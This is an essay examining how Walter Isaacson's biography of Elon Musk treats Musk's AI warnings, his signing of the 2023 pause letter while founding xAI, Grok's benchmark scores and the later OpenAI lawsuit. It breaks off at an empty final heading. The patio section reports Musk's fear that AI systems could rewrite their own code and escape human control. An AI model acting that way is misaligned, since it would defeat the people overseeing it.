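# How Walter Isaacson's "Elon Musk" treats Musk's AI warnings and his AI companies

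## What Musk signed and what he was building

*Elon Musk* is a biography by Walter Isaacson, the American writer whose earlier subjects include Steve Jobs and Albert Einstein. Simon & Schuster published it on 12 September 2023. Isaacson had two years of access to Musk, who did not read the book before it came out. Its 95 short chapters are mostly about Musk's family, his cars, his rockets and his purchase of Twitter. The late chapters reach the spring of 2023, when Musk was warning that artificial intelligence could end humanity and also setting up a company to build it. The company, xAI (Isaacson writes it X.AI), makes the chatbot Grok.

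A person can consistently fear a technology and build it if he thinks that others will build it anyway and that he would do it more safely. Musk has argued roughly that. A biographer can explain this position, accept it or question it. Isaacson explains it when he finds a cause in Musk himself, such as his childhood, his temper or a need to be in charge. He accepts it when he repeats Musk's justification without comment, and he questions it when he sets contrary facts or witnesses beside it. He can do all three on one page, and explaining can easily become accepting, because a reader who has just learned why Musk is driven to do something may forget to ask whether his reasons are good.

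Questioning takes material from outside Musk's own account, and by the time the book appeared there was a fair amount of it.

### The record for 2023

By 2023, Musk had been warning about AI for years. In August 2017 he wrote on Twitter that AI carried "Vastly more risk than North Korea", and a few weeks later that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Fortune (2023) reprinted both posts when xAI launched. He had also helped fund OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, when it started as a nonprofit in 2015, and he left it in 2018.

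- March: Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated a business called X.AI in Nevada. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report, cite the state filing for the month and give no day. Musk's patio conversation with Isaacson about AI, which the book recounts, took place the same month.
- 22 March: This is the date on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Musk's signature was news within a week: Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported it in TIME on 29 March.
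- April: The Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that Musk was asking investors in Tesla and SpaceX to help fund an AI startup. By the paper's account he had already acquired thousands of processors from Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips.
- 12 July: xAI went public with a website that listed twelve men, Musk included. Most of them had worked at Google or at DeepMind, its London AI laboratory.
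- 3 November: xAI announced Grok. Pringle (2023), in *Meet Grok*, gives 4 November, but the company's own page carries the earlier date.

The hardest thing to establish is when the recruiting took place. *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule*, a long article by Ronan Farrow in the New Yorker (21 August 2023), connects it most directly to the letter. Farrow reported that in the period when Musk endorsed a pause, he was working to build xAI, hiring from major competitors, including OpenAI, and contacting Nvidia's leadership. Farrow's source for the Nvidia contact is one unnamed person with knowledge of the conversation. The date of the company's registration is better supported. Farrow writes that Musk completed it in the month the letter went out, which matches the Nevada filing.

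Farrow wrote that it was hard to tell whether Musk's interest in AI came from scientific wonder and altruism or from a wish to dominate a new industry. Several entrepreneurs who had founded companies with Musk leaned towards the second explanation, and suggested that the arrival of Google and Microsoft had turned AI into a prize, as space and electric cars had been before. People involved in OpenAI's early years told Farrow that Musk had been frustrated by his lack of control there. Farrow's article came out three weeks before Isaacson's book, probably too late for Isaacson to use, but the Financial Times story had been out since April.

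When xAI launched, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone who called for a pause while speeding up his own work. In the same interview he called Musk one of the great entrepreneurs of our time. He was harsher with Farrow, summing up Musk's approach as "A.I. can only be saved if I deliver, if I build it". He did not want people with "Messiah complexes" to build it. Hoffman is hardly neutral, since he had sat on OpenAI's board and co-founded Inflection AI, whose model xAI would soon list among those Grok had beaten. But his complaint about the pause can be checked against what Musk did and when.

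### Whether Musk broke the letter's terms

On the available evidence, he did not. The request was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop immediately, for "at least 6 months", training anything "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated this on 31 March, but gave a slightly different threshold of models "larger than GPT-4".

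Only training could fall under that request, which did not cover founding a company, hiring researchers or buying chips. Counting from 22 March, the six months ended on 22 September. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) says that the company trained a prototype, Grok-0, after the July launch. Grok-0 had 33 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. xAI developed Grok-1, the model behind the first public Grok, over the four months before November. So xAI was training language models during the six months, and it published their scores beside GPT-4's.

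| Test | Grok-0 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-school maths word problems (GSM8k) | 56.8% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 65.7% | 73.0% | 86.4% |
| Writing Python code (HumanEval) | 39.7% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| Middle- and high-school mathematics (MATH) | 15.7% | 23.9% | 42.5% |
| Hungarian national school exam in maths | 37% | 59% | 68% |

Grok-1 scored below GPT-4 on every test, narrowly on code and by a wide margin on the standard maths problems. xAI reported these scores itself, but it had little reason to make its new product look weaker than the competition. The letter does not define "more powerful", but Grok-1 also ranks below GPT-4 if the term refers to training rather than test results, since xAI counted GPT-4 among the models trained with significantly more data and computing power than Grok-1.

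A lab cannot know how strong a model will be until it has trained it, so perhaps the letter's threshold should apply to what the lab is attempting. xAI was plainly trying to catch up with ChatGPT, but its 33-billion-parameter prototype was not much of an attempt to pass GPT-4. When xAI wrote in November that it was preparing its "next jump in model capabilities", the six months the letter asked for had been over for six weeks.

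The better objection is that the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months. The signatories also wrote that labs should develop powerful AI only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. The labs did not pause, and the joint protocols that the pause was supposed to produce did not follow. On this reading, any system xAI trained past GPT-4's level would go against what Musk had signed, whatever the date. This is a demanding reading of a short letter, and it counts more against Musk's later models than against anything he did in 2023.

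The signatories described the pause as "a stepping back from the dangerous race" to ever-larger models. Musk's own plan meant joining that race, even if late. In a remark Farrow quotes, he described it as a "third option" that was "starting very late in the game".

### Whether he should have disclosed xAI

Musk comes off worse here. A pause above GPT-4's level would have held OpenAI where it was without holding back a company that had no model, so xAI could have spent the six months catching up with its main rival. Whatever his motives, Musk stood to benefit, and anyone weighing his signature in March 2023 would have wanted to know that. His silence about it is more awkward because he and the other signatories insisted that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

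The order of events within March matters less than it seems, because when Musk signed, he either already had an AI company or was about to register one. The Verge's live report of his later lawsuit against OpenAI, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (2026), places the signing shortly before he incorporated xAI. Metz and McBride, like Farrow, give only the month of the incorporation.

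Some things count in Musk's favour. The Nevada filing was a public record, and the Financial Times reported the outline of the story within weeks. Metz and McBride wrote in July that Musk had been hinting for months at an alternative to ChatGPT. His commercial interest does not make his fear false, and he had been voicing it for six years before he had a chatbot to sell. xAI also took on Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which warns of existential danger from AI, and the pause letter cites a paper he co-wrote on the subject. This is decent evidence that Musk meant what he signed, but it does not help people who read his name on the letter without knowing about the company.

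### What Musk has said since

Musk first answered the charge of hypocrisy on X (formerly Twitter) on 5 November 2023, two days after the date on the Grok announcement. In the reply, which Pringle quotes, he said he had signed "knowing it was futile" and wanted "to be on record as recommending a pause". This defence is stronger than it sounds, because someone who expects no pause can still recommend one while preparing for the world he expects. But it reduces his signature to a gesture, and the reply does not address disclosure.

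When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. That answer expresses curiosity about the outcome, with no mention of preventing harm, and it fits poorly with the idea that he builds AI to make it safe.

Musk had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning what he said were promises to stay a nonprofit. On 30 April 2026, while Musk was under oath, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, raised the pause letter and asked why he had not disclosed xAI. According to The Verge, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed. The live report is a running summary and quotes only that fragment, so he may have said more. As reported, the reply does not explain why he did not disclose xAI, because the letter's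 non-binding status would only answer an accusation that he had broken its terms. Pointing to the other signatories (the institute now counts 31,810) does not help much either, since most presumably were not starting AI companies.

Savitt, who was paid to make Musk look bad, spent hours implying that Musk's safety worries grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). His colleague Sarah Eddy made a related point in her closing argument, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. She argued that if Musk really believed advanced AI had to come from an open-source nonprofit, he would have set up xAI as one rather than as a for-profit.

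The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had no side in the case, noticed the same thing. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), quotes her telling Musk's lawyers that their client, "despite these risks", was creating a company "in the exact same space". She then ordered both sides to keep AI's danger to humanity out of the trial. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May, and Musk said he would appeal. Because of the judge's order, the jury did not decide whether his fear is sincere or his justification sound. In August 2026 he was still defending the effort to build powerful AI before others do, which is closer to the "third option" of 2023 than to the curiosity of 2025.

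xAI is now part of SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI, as in Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*, and Musk conceded at the trial, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*, that it had a "very small market share". Hoffman told a podcast in June, in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported, that it was "a complete train wreck", while Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* took Musk's 2026 deal with Anthropic, a rival AI company, as a sign that he was not ahead.

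## What the book says about the warnings and the companies

AI takes up little of the biography. Three chapters contain most of the AI story, one on the years 2012 to 2015 and two near the end ("AI for Cars" and "AI for Humans"), and together they fill about twenty of more than 600 pages. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an adaptation published in TIME six days before the book came out, tells much of the same story. It repeats some of the book word for word, but it also makes cuts and changes the order in at least one place.

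### From DeepMind to OpenAI

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, visited Musk at his rocket factory. Musk told him that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and put $5 million into DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it was doing".

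Musk first responded to a warning about AI by buying part of DeepMind, a company that was building it. Isaacson repeats the explanation that the investment was a way to monitor the company. He doesn't ask what a stake that size would let Musk see or prevent, and it did not let him prevent much. A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page of Google, and at the end of 2013 he learned that Google was planning to buy it. He spent an hour on Skype, in an upstairs closet at a party in Los Angeles, trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said. Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

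By then, according to Isaacson, Musk and Page had quarrelled at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley. Musk said that without safeguards, machines might replace people or wipe them out. Page asked why that would matter, since it would be the next stage of evolution, and a machine's consciousness might be worth as much as a person's. He called Musk a "specist", meaning someone biased towards his own species, and Musk agreed that he was "pro-human". Isaacson presents Page's argument fairly, and nobody else in the adaptation disputes that human survival should come first.

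Isaacson's date for the argument is doubtful. Rivlin (2025) puts a bitter argument about AI between Musk and Page in the summer of 2015, and The New York Times (2023) interviewed two guests from Musk's birthday party that year for its report on the same rivalries. The two may have argued more than once, since Musk raised the subject "almost obsessively" when he stayed at Page's house. But Isaacson writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" by Google's plan to buy DeepMind, and an argument in 2015 cannot explain what Musk did in 2013.

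Musk tried other things before he started a laboratory. Page agreed to a safety council, which met once, at SpaceX. Musk decided it was worthless. Isaacson reports only Musk's verdict, although Hassabis, whom he quotes elsewhere, also attended. In May 2015 Musk asked President Obama to consider regulating AI, and concluded that Obama understood the risk but would not act on it.

That month Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence released around the lawsuit. In Isaacson's account, the argument for OpenAI was different. Musk and Altman decided over dinner in Palo Alto that many competing AI systems would check one another and so be safer than a few under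 corporate control. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if safety comes from having many systems, it should not matter much who is first.

OpenAI then hired Ilya Sutskever away from Google for a salary of $1.9 million, according to Fortune (2023), whose report draws on the book. Page stopped seeing Musk. Isaacson reports, from Musk's own recollection, that Musk justified himself by telling Page that no "countervailing force" would have been necessary if Page had not been "so cavalier about AI safety".

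### The break with OpenAI

In both the book and the adaptation, Isaacson writes that Musk broke with OpenAI in 2018 because he was determined to develop AI "at his own companies". Musk wanted to fold OpenAI into Tesla, and the OpenAI team refused. Fortune (2023), in an article on xAI's launch, adds that he had proposed taking control of OpenAI himself, and that he changed his mind about a large planned donation after the refusal.

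A few paragraphs earlier in the adaptation, Musk describes OpenAI as a kind of AI "not controlled by any one person or corporation". Musk also ran Tesla, which is a corporation. Isaacson includes both Musk's description of OpenAI and his role at Tesla but does not compare them.

Isaacson's *Elon Musk* also gives Musk a reason that TIME leaves out, which is that he thought OpenAI was "falling behind Google". In the book, Musk's interest in AI leads to Neuralink (his brain-implant company), the Optimus robot and the Dojo supercomputer, and the break with OpenAI comes afterwards. TIME puts the break first and then says, "So Musk decided to forge ahead with building rival AI teams", Neuralink among them. TIME's order cannot be right for Neuralink, whose chapter in the book begins in 2017. It also presents Musk as building these things because OpenAI had turned him down, a rivalry that is less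 important in the book.

### Tesla's cars and the claim to be ahead

In chapter 93, "AI for Cars", a Tesla engineer, Dhaval Shroff, shows Musk a new kind of self-driving software. A forum user's copy of the chapter opens under the heading *Cars that learn from humans*. Tesla's older software followed rules that engineers had written by hand, such as stopping at red lights and staying between lane markers. The new "neural network planner" learned from video of people driving. Human graders picked out clips in which a driver had handled a situation well, and the network learned to choose the path those drivers had taken in similar situations. It worked badly until it had trained on about a million clips, and became very good after a million and a half.

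In mid-April 2023 Musk tried the software on a 25-minute drive through Palo Alto. He never touched the wheel, though he tapped the accelerator a couple of times when the car drove too cautiously. Isaacson then says in his own voice that the video from Tesla's fleet gave the company "a huge advantage over other car and AI companies". His evidence is one good drive and the word of people who worked at Tesla. Shroff even promises that a car using the planner will never have a collision, and Isaacson doesn't question this.

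Isaacson is much harder on Musk's forecasts elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Greenspun (2023) reprints. Without relying on an outside expert, he lists Musk's own dated predictions about self-driving, which he says Musk made almost every year. Asked in May 2017 when a Tesla owner could fall asleep at the wheel and wake up at the destination, Musk said about two years. In late 2018 he said Tesla was on track to do it the next year, and in early 2019 he was "certain" that the full self-driving features would be complete that year.

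Isaacson drops that caution when he reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. He adds the requirement that the machine also operate in the physical world, as people do in factories and offices. Tesla was working on AI that moves machines through physical space, which Musk calls "real-world AI". Isaacson concedes that Musk was far behind OpenAI in chatbots but says that Tesla was far ahead in real-world AI, and he concludes that "his engineers were actually ahead of OpenAI" in creating AGI.

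Isaacson's conclusion that Tesla is ahead does not follow. If AGI needs both abilities and each company leads in one, calling Tesla ahead requires some reason to think that the physical half is harder or nearer to completion. Isaacson's only support is Musk's remark that Tesla would win if it and OpenAI had to swap tasks. Perhaps Isaacson meant the passage to paraphrase Musk, since it begins with "He admitted". But he does not attribute the conclusion itself to Musk, and the word "actually" makes it sound like Isaacson's own finding. This is the clearest case in the AI story of Isaacson accepting Musk's view.

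### Why Musk came back to chatbots

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google followed with its chatbot Bard. Isaacson writes that Musk worried that chatbots controlled by Microsoft and Google might become infected with the "woke-mind virus", his name for progressive politics he considers excessive. Musk also worried that self-learning systems might turn on humanity and, more immediately, that chatbots might flood Twitter with disinformation and financial scams.

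Isaacson then turns from Musk's fears to his character. He writes that Musk's "compulsion to ride to the rescue kicked in", and that Musk resented having "founded and funded" OpenAI but now being "left out of the fray". Isaacson calls AI "the biggest storm brewing" and says nobody was more attracted to a storm than Musk.

In the prologue, Isaacson already describes in Musk "an attraction, sometimes a craving, for storm and drama". Musk's brother Kimbal calls him "a drama magnet" and says this is his compulsion. Peter Thiel, his partner at PayPal, says that Musk "wants risk for its own sake". By the time the book reaches AI, readers have seen this pattern for hundreds of pages, and it is a convincing explanation of his involvement. It should also worry them, because a man who resents being left out and enjoys a crisis would have gone into AI whether or not that made anyone safer. Thiel's remark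 is also a reason to doubt that Musk should handle a technology he thinks could kill everyone.

Isaacson does not draw that conclusion, and his phrasing undermines it. By saying that Musk rides to the rescue, he accepts that someone needs rescuing and that Musk is the man to do it. "Founded and funded" is also generous to Musk. OpenAI (2024) put Musk's donations at less than $45 million and those of other donors at more than $90 million. OpenAI was fighting his lawsuit at the time and had a strong reason to understate his role, but it did give specific sums.

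Altman is the only critic of Musk's thinking on AI safety in this part of the story. In February 2023 Musk summoned him to Twitter and demanded to know how a nonprofit funded by donations could turn into a business. Musk refused Altman's offer of shares and then attacked OpenAI in public. Isaacson writes that Altman felt Musk "had not drilled down enough into the complexity" of AI safety. This is a serious charge against a man about to start an AI company in the name of safety, but Isaacson gives it one sentence and no example of anything Musk had missed. In the next sentence Altman grants that Musk's concern is sincere, and then Isaacson quotes him telling the journalist Kara Swisher that Musk is "a jerk" who "does really care". The criticism ends up being about Musk's manners. Readers could also discount Altman's view because he was a competitor, whereas the same complaint from an independent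 researcher would have been harder to dismiss.

### The patio

In March 2023 Musk texted Isaacson that he had important things to discuss and added, "Can only be done in person." They met in Austin at the house of Shivon Zilis, a Neuralink executive and the mother of two of Musk's children. Musk had them leave their phones indoors in case someone used them to listen in. As the three sat by the pool, Musk asked what anyone could do to make AI safe.

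Musk said human intelligence was levelling off because people were having too few children, while computer intelligence was growing exponentially. AI systems, he said, could teach themselves and even upgrade their own code. The moment when they outpaced people and escaped human control "could happen sooner than we expected". Isaacson was struck by "the oddness of the scene", with toddlers, a sunny pool and talk of reaching Mars before an AI apocalypse. He later told Gizmodo's Ackerman that Musk "has his apocalyptic moods".

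After a long silence, Musk wondered aloud whether Twitter deserved so much of his time. Isaacson began to speak, but Musk guessed the question and asked it himself: "So what should my time be spent on?" He answered that it should go to launching Starship and getting to Mars. He said he also had to work on making AI safe, adding, "That's why I'm starting an AI company."

That "why" needs an argument, and Isaacson does not ask for one. Instead, he notes that with xAI, Musk would be running six companies, three times as many as Steve Jobs at his peak. Whether Musk can give them all enough attention is a reasonable worry, but in the scene as Isaacson tells it, he never asks how another AI company would make AI safer.

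Chapter 93 also complicates Musk's answer. Isaacson writes there that in December 2022, three months before the patio conversation, Musk was already thinking about hiring AI experts "to compete with OpenAI". Isaacson presents the plan's purpose as competition, though safety could also have been a motive, since Musk had worried about AI for a decade by then.

In April Musk gave the xAI team three goals: a bot that could write computer code, a politically neutral rival to OpenAI's chatbots, and an AGI that would seek truth. Only the third was obviously connected to human survival. A month earlier Musk had been frightened of AI that could rewrite its own code. A tool that completes a programmer's lines is far from that, but it is at least a step in that direction, and Isaacson lists the goal without comment.

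### How far Isaacson tests the justifications

Musk gives three reasons for thinking that AI can be built safely. The oldest is that many competing systems will keep one another in check. Isaacson reports that Musk and Altman "concluded" this, but he doesn't examine it. An obvious objection is that more competitors also make the race faster and leave less time for care, which was the worry behind the pause letter. xAI fits the theory to some extent, since a third strong competitor spreads power more widely than two. But Musk had tried to put OpenAI under Tesla in 2018, so Isaacson should also have examined how committed Musk was to the theory.

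Musk's next idea is that AI should be an extension of what individual people want, so that it cannot develop goals of its own. He offered this as one rationale for Neuralink. If AI has to serve human interests, Isaacson asks, "who among us should get to determine what those interests are?" It is a good question, but he goes straight on to Musk's idea of tying AI to people. Three years later, a remark by the judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI gave the question some weight. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) quotes the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, telling the lawyers she suspected that a number of people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

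Neuralink's timing is also a problem. Musk tells Isaacson that the company might reach its goal of protecting people from "evil AI" in "a few decades", if it finds commercial uses to pay for the work. But on the patio he thinks machines may escape control sooner than expected. If he is right about the machines, the implants will probably come too late. An AI that faithfully extends a person's will would also do so for the scammers Musk feared on Twitter.

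The newest justification is truth-seeking AI. Musk told Isaacson that giving an AI the goal of understanding the universe "would probably lead it to want to preserve humanity", because people are an interesting part of the universe. For this to work, engineers must be able to give a machine that goal and make it last. The machine must then find people more interesting than anything else it could do with the planet. It must also respond to that interest by leaving them alive and free, though a curious machine might be satisfied with keeping only a few people. Musk's "probably" is weak support for an argument that depends on all of this. The idea also contradicts the previous one, because an AI that cares about the universe and wants to preserve people has goals of its own, which Musk had hoped to prevent by tying AI to human will.

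Isaacson raises none of this. The idea of truth-seeking AI reminds him of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the Douglas Adams comic novel that pulled the young Musk out of a depression. He calls the novel the "formative (perhaps too formative?)" bible of Musk's childhood. The parenthesis is the only doubt he expresses about truth-seeking AI, and it concerns where Musk got the idea, which doesn't settle whether the idea is right.

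The novel is an odd source of hope that a machine looking for ultimate truth will look after people, and it could have supplied a better objection. In an earlier passage of the biography, which the hosts of the podcast If Books Could Kill read aloud, Isaacson retells the novel's best-known joke, in which a supercomputer works for millions of years on the ultimate question and answers "42", but nobody knows what the question was. One of the hosts points out that the plot depends on the demolition of the Earth to make way for a kind of highway.

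In the same passage of the TIME adaptation, Isaacson writes that Musk's overriding mission "had always been" to ensure that AI developed in a way that helped human consciousness endure. But by Isaacson's own account, Musk took up the danger of AI in 2012, at Hassabis's suggestion. As a student, Musk had listed the internet, sustainable energy and space travel as the things that would most affect humanity. Isaacson may have meant "always" to cover only the time since Musk became involved with AI, but he should have said so.

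In the TIME adaptation of Isaacson's book, nobody challenges Musk's idea of truth-seeking AI as sharply as Bill Gates challenges his plans for Mars. The Los Angeles Times' *The biggest ideas and pettiest rages in Walter Isaacson's Elon Musk biography* (2023) quotes Gates telling Isaacson that Musk is "overboard on Mars" and making fun of the idea that colonists would come back to restore humanity after a nuclear war.

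### The missing letter and the free-speech comparison

The TIME adaptation does not mention the pause letter, so its readers learned about Musk's fear and his company but not that he had asked other laboratories to stop. The adaptation moves from the patio in March to the xAI team's goals in April, and Musk signed the letter between those events or very close to them. SuperSummary's study guide, *Elon Musk*, does not mention the letter in its summary of "AI for Humans", and neither does the text of chapter 93. A summary can easily omit a sentence, so the letter may still appear somewhere in the book.

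That omission makes Musk's position look more consistent than it was, because he was asking his rivals to pause while he prepared to compete with them. Chapter 93 contains some evidence of the preparations. At the Tesla meeting after the April test drive, Musk announced that he had bought 10,000 more AI chips for use at Twitter. Isaacson adds, as a cliffhanger, that a "superstar AI engineer" whom Musk had hired that week for a "secret new project" was listening in. The meeting took place within a month of the date on the letter.

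Isaacson does point out some of Musk's contradictions. Musk bought Twitter as a champion of free speech, but his lieutenants then searched employees' internal messages and social media posts and fired people who had expressed dissent. Isaacson's comment, which SuperSummary quotes, is that "Unfettered free speech did not extend to the workplace". He also writes, in a passage that PhilSTAR Life quotes, that Musk thought of Twitter as a technology company "when in fact it was an advertising medium". He makes no similar comment on AI, though he could easily have written that Musk's call for a pause did not extend to his own plans. The contradiction at Twitter was perhaps easier to see, because it had produced angry former employees, while xAI in the spring of 2023 had only a few hires and some goals.

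### The closing pages

The last chapter is about the first test flight of the full Starship rocket in April 2023. Some of its engines failed and controllers destroyed it over the water, but Musk counted the flight a success because the rocket had got well clear of the launch site and produced data. Isaacson then asks whether Musk's daring excuses his callousness and recklessness. "The answer is no, of course not," he writes, in lines that the Los Angeles Times quotes. A few paragraphs later he asks whether "a restrained Musk" would accomplish as much as "a Musk unbound". He compares Musk's character to a woven cloth whose dark strands are hard to remove "without unraveling the whole cloth", a line that Warwick quotes. The book ends by saying that great innovators can be reckless, even toxic, and crazy "enough to think they can change the world".

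Isaacson refuses to excuse Musk's faults but then suggests that the achievements depend on them. Isaacson's examples are rockets that reached orbit and the shift to electric cars. Readers can weigh those results against the people Musk hurt along the way, but they can't do the same for xAI, which had not yet produced anything.

Recklessness could also do more harm in AI than in rocketry, if Musk is right about the danger. Isaacson sums up Musk's approach to rockets as "Move fast, blow things up, repeat". Musk tells his managers to question every requirement, including any that comes from "the safety department". This approach served SpaceX well, because engineers can build another rocket when an uncrewed one explodes. Musk fears that there may be no chance to recover from the first serious AI failure, but Isaacson never asks whether a man who works this way should build AI.

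## What Isaacson said about it in interviews

On 13 September 2023, the day after the book was published, two interviewers asked Isaacson whether he thought Musk was right about AI. Musk was in Washington that day, discussing AI with senators alongside Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg.

### A matter of mood

Heather Landy, executive editor of the business site Quartz, asked Isaacson whether everyone should worry about Google's work on AI or whether Musk's concern was "just one of his manufactured dramas". Isaacson called it "an apocalyptic drama that he believes" and said that Musk was maybe "a little bit overdramatizing things". He said Musk had done the same when he feared that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, would draw him into a nuclear war over Ukraine. But Isaacson also said that AI "could be a problem". He agreed with Musk that the United States needed a regulatory agency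 staffed by experts, like the one for aviation, because Congress should not be writing the rules on the fly.

In Gizmodo's *He Has His Apocalyptic Moods*, Dan Ackerman asked Isaacson whether Musk had convinced him that AI was an existential threat that people must carefully control. Isaacson replied with another question, "Does he really believe it could be a danger?", and answered that one. He said Musk has "apocalyptic moods" that "don't last all 24 hours of the day". In one of these moods, Isaacson said, Musk thinks that a surprise Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea will end in nuclear war, or that AI will run amok if it isn't connected to human agency. Isaacson never says in the published interview whether Musk convinced him, but Gizmodo edited and condensed the conversation, so he may have said more.

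Explaining Musk's AI warnings by his moods makes them seem more sincere, because a man who often fears catastrophe probably did not invent this fear to sell a chatbot. It also makes the warnings easier to dismiss, because he fears so much else. But Musk's temperament is not evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous, and he got this particular worry from Demis Hassabis, who knew far more about AI than he did.

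The comparison with Crimea is weaker than it sounds. Isaacson told Ackerman that Musk had spoken to the Russian ambassador, who had cited a doctrine allowing nuclear retaliation for an attack on the homeland. So Musk had a reason, good or bad, for that fear too. He refused to let the Ukrainians use Starlink for the attack, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had agreed.

"Moods" is also an odd word for Musk's fear of AI. His level of alarm may well vary from hour to hour, but by Isaacson's own account, Musk had feared AI for eleven years, since 2012, and had repeatedly acted on that fear.

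Isaacson's judgement that Musk overdramatizes is missing from the TIME adaptation. The closest he comes there is to remark on how odd the scene on the patio was and to ask whether a comic novel had shaped Musk too much. Readers of the book learn that Musk craves drama and can infer that he overdramatizes, but Isaacson says so only when a journalist asks. Including that judgement would have changed the AI story considerably, because readers would see Musk's attempt to avert the danger differently if they knew Isaacson thought he had exaggerated it.

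Isaacson knowingly left at least one opinion out of the book. He told Ackerman that history would not look kindly on what Musk was doing with Twitter, and that society had failed to make social media platforms take responsibility. He called this "a controversial take" and added, "I don't put it in the book". He may also have left out opinions about AI, but nobody asked him whether he had.

### Sincerity and hypocrisy

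Isaacson returned to Musk's sincerity in *On Musk*, a four-part podcast of behind-the-scenes stories from the biography. He is convinced that Musk believes in his missions, and his theory is that Musk came to believe in them because people become the mask they wear. He makes an exception for Twitter, because he does not believe the mission that Musk gave as his reason for buying it.

The theory of the mask is plausible, but if Musk came to believe in a mission by performing it, his belief today is weak evidence of why he took up the role. Isaacson also makes an exception for Twitter. He thinks Musk sometimes attaches a noble purpose to something he wanted for other reasons, so it is fair to ask whether xAI is another case. The book describes Musk's resentment and his plans to compete with OpenAI, and both are grounds for suspicion.

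In the same series, Isaacson concedes that Musk may push self-driving cars too fast. He is more cautious here than in the book's chapter on Tesla's new software. He had defended Musk's habit of pushing too hard to Landy, who brought up a robot on Tesla's assembly line that was running at 20% of its maximum speed. As Isaacson remembered it, Musk rewrote the code, turned the robot up to about 80%, found that it no longer worked properly and had to turn it down a little. Musk believes that nobody finds the right speed without pushing too hard and sometimes blowing things up. That is sensible enough in a factory, but on a public road the experiment puts other people at risk, and Isaacson's concession suggests that he sees the difference. He could have made the same point about AI, which Musk himself considers a risk to everyone.

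Isaacson was bluntest in *Walter Isaacson*, an episode of Margaret Hoover's PBS interview programme *Firing Line* broadcast on 29 September 2023. Hoover asked why Musk blamed the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, for Twitter's lost advertising. Isaacson said that for a while Musk had blamed anybody who advocated a boycott, "which is obviously hypocritical". He said that someone who believes in free speech should accept that other people may call for a boycott.

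Isaacson reached that verdict by comparing a principle Musk professes with what Musk did. He could have done the same with the pause letter and Musk's silence about xAI. Isaacson was also willing to name a commercial motive. When Hoover asked why Musk attacks censorship in America but says so little about it in China, Isaacson answered that this was "partly business related", since Musk has a big factory there.

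Hoover did not ask about the danger of AI. Isaacson brought up AI himself, but only to predict that Musk's attention would move from Twitter to AI, the Optimus robot and self-driving cars. He also complained that America had "more regulators than people who are innovators" and said he admired Musk for questioning every regulation. Two weeks earlier, Isaacson had wanted a new regulator for AI. The two views are compatible if AI is an exception, but Isaacson did not say that it was.

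Isaacson was firmer about Ukraine. He told Hoover that no individual should be able to decide whether an attack goes ahead, and that the government should probably make such decisions. If AI could end humanity, as Musk thinks, then the choices of the people building it are at least as serious as a decision about a satellite network.

### What nobody asked in 2023

In these three interviews, nobody asked Isaacson about the pause letter or why Musk was founding an AI company when he was so afraid of AI. xAI came up in the Landy interview only because she remarked that Musk had about half a dozen companies. Isaacson said there were seven, "because the new xAI is a company". He had just described Musk's apocalyptic vision of AI, but neither he nor Landy connected it to xAI.

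Isaacson probably reached his largest audience that month through an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman's video of it had 58 million views on Twitter by Isaacson's count. The chapter list for the episode, *Walter Isaacson*, has headings on Musk's humour, Twitter, hiring, firing and time management but none on AI, though the subject could have come up under one of the others.

The interviewers had many other subjects to cover, and the Crimea story was the news that week. But the signature and xAI were both public by then, and few people outside the company were better placed than Isaacson to explain them.

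### The 2026 conversation

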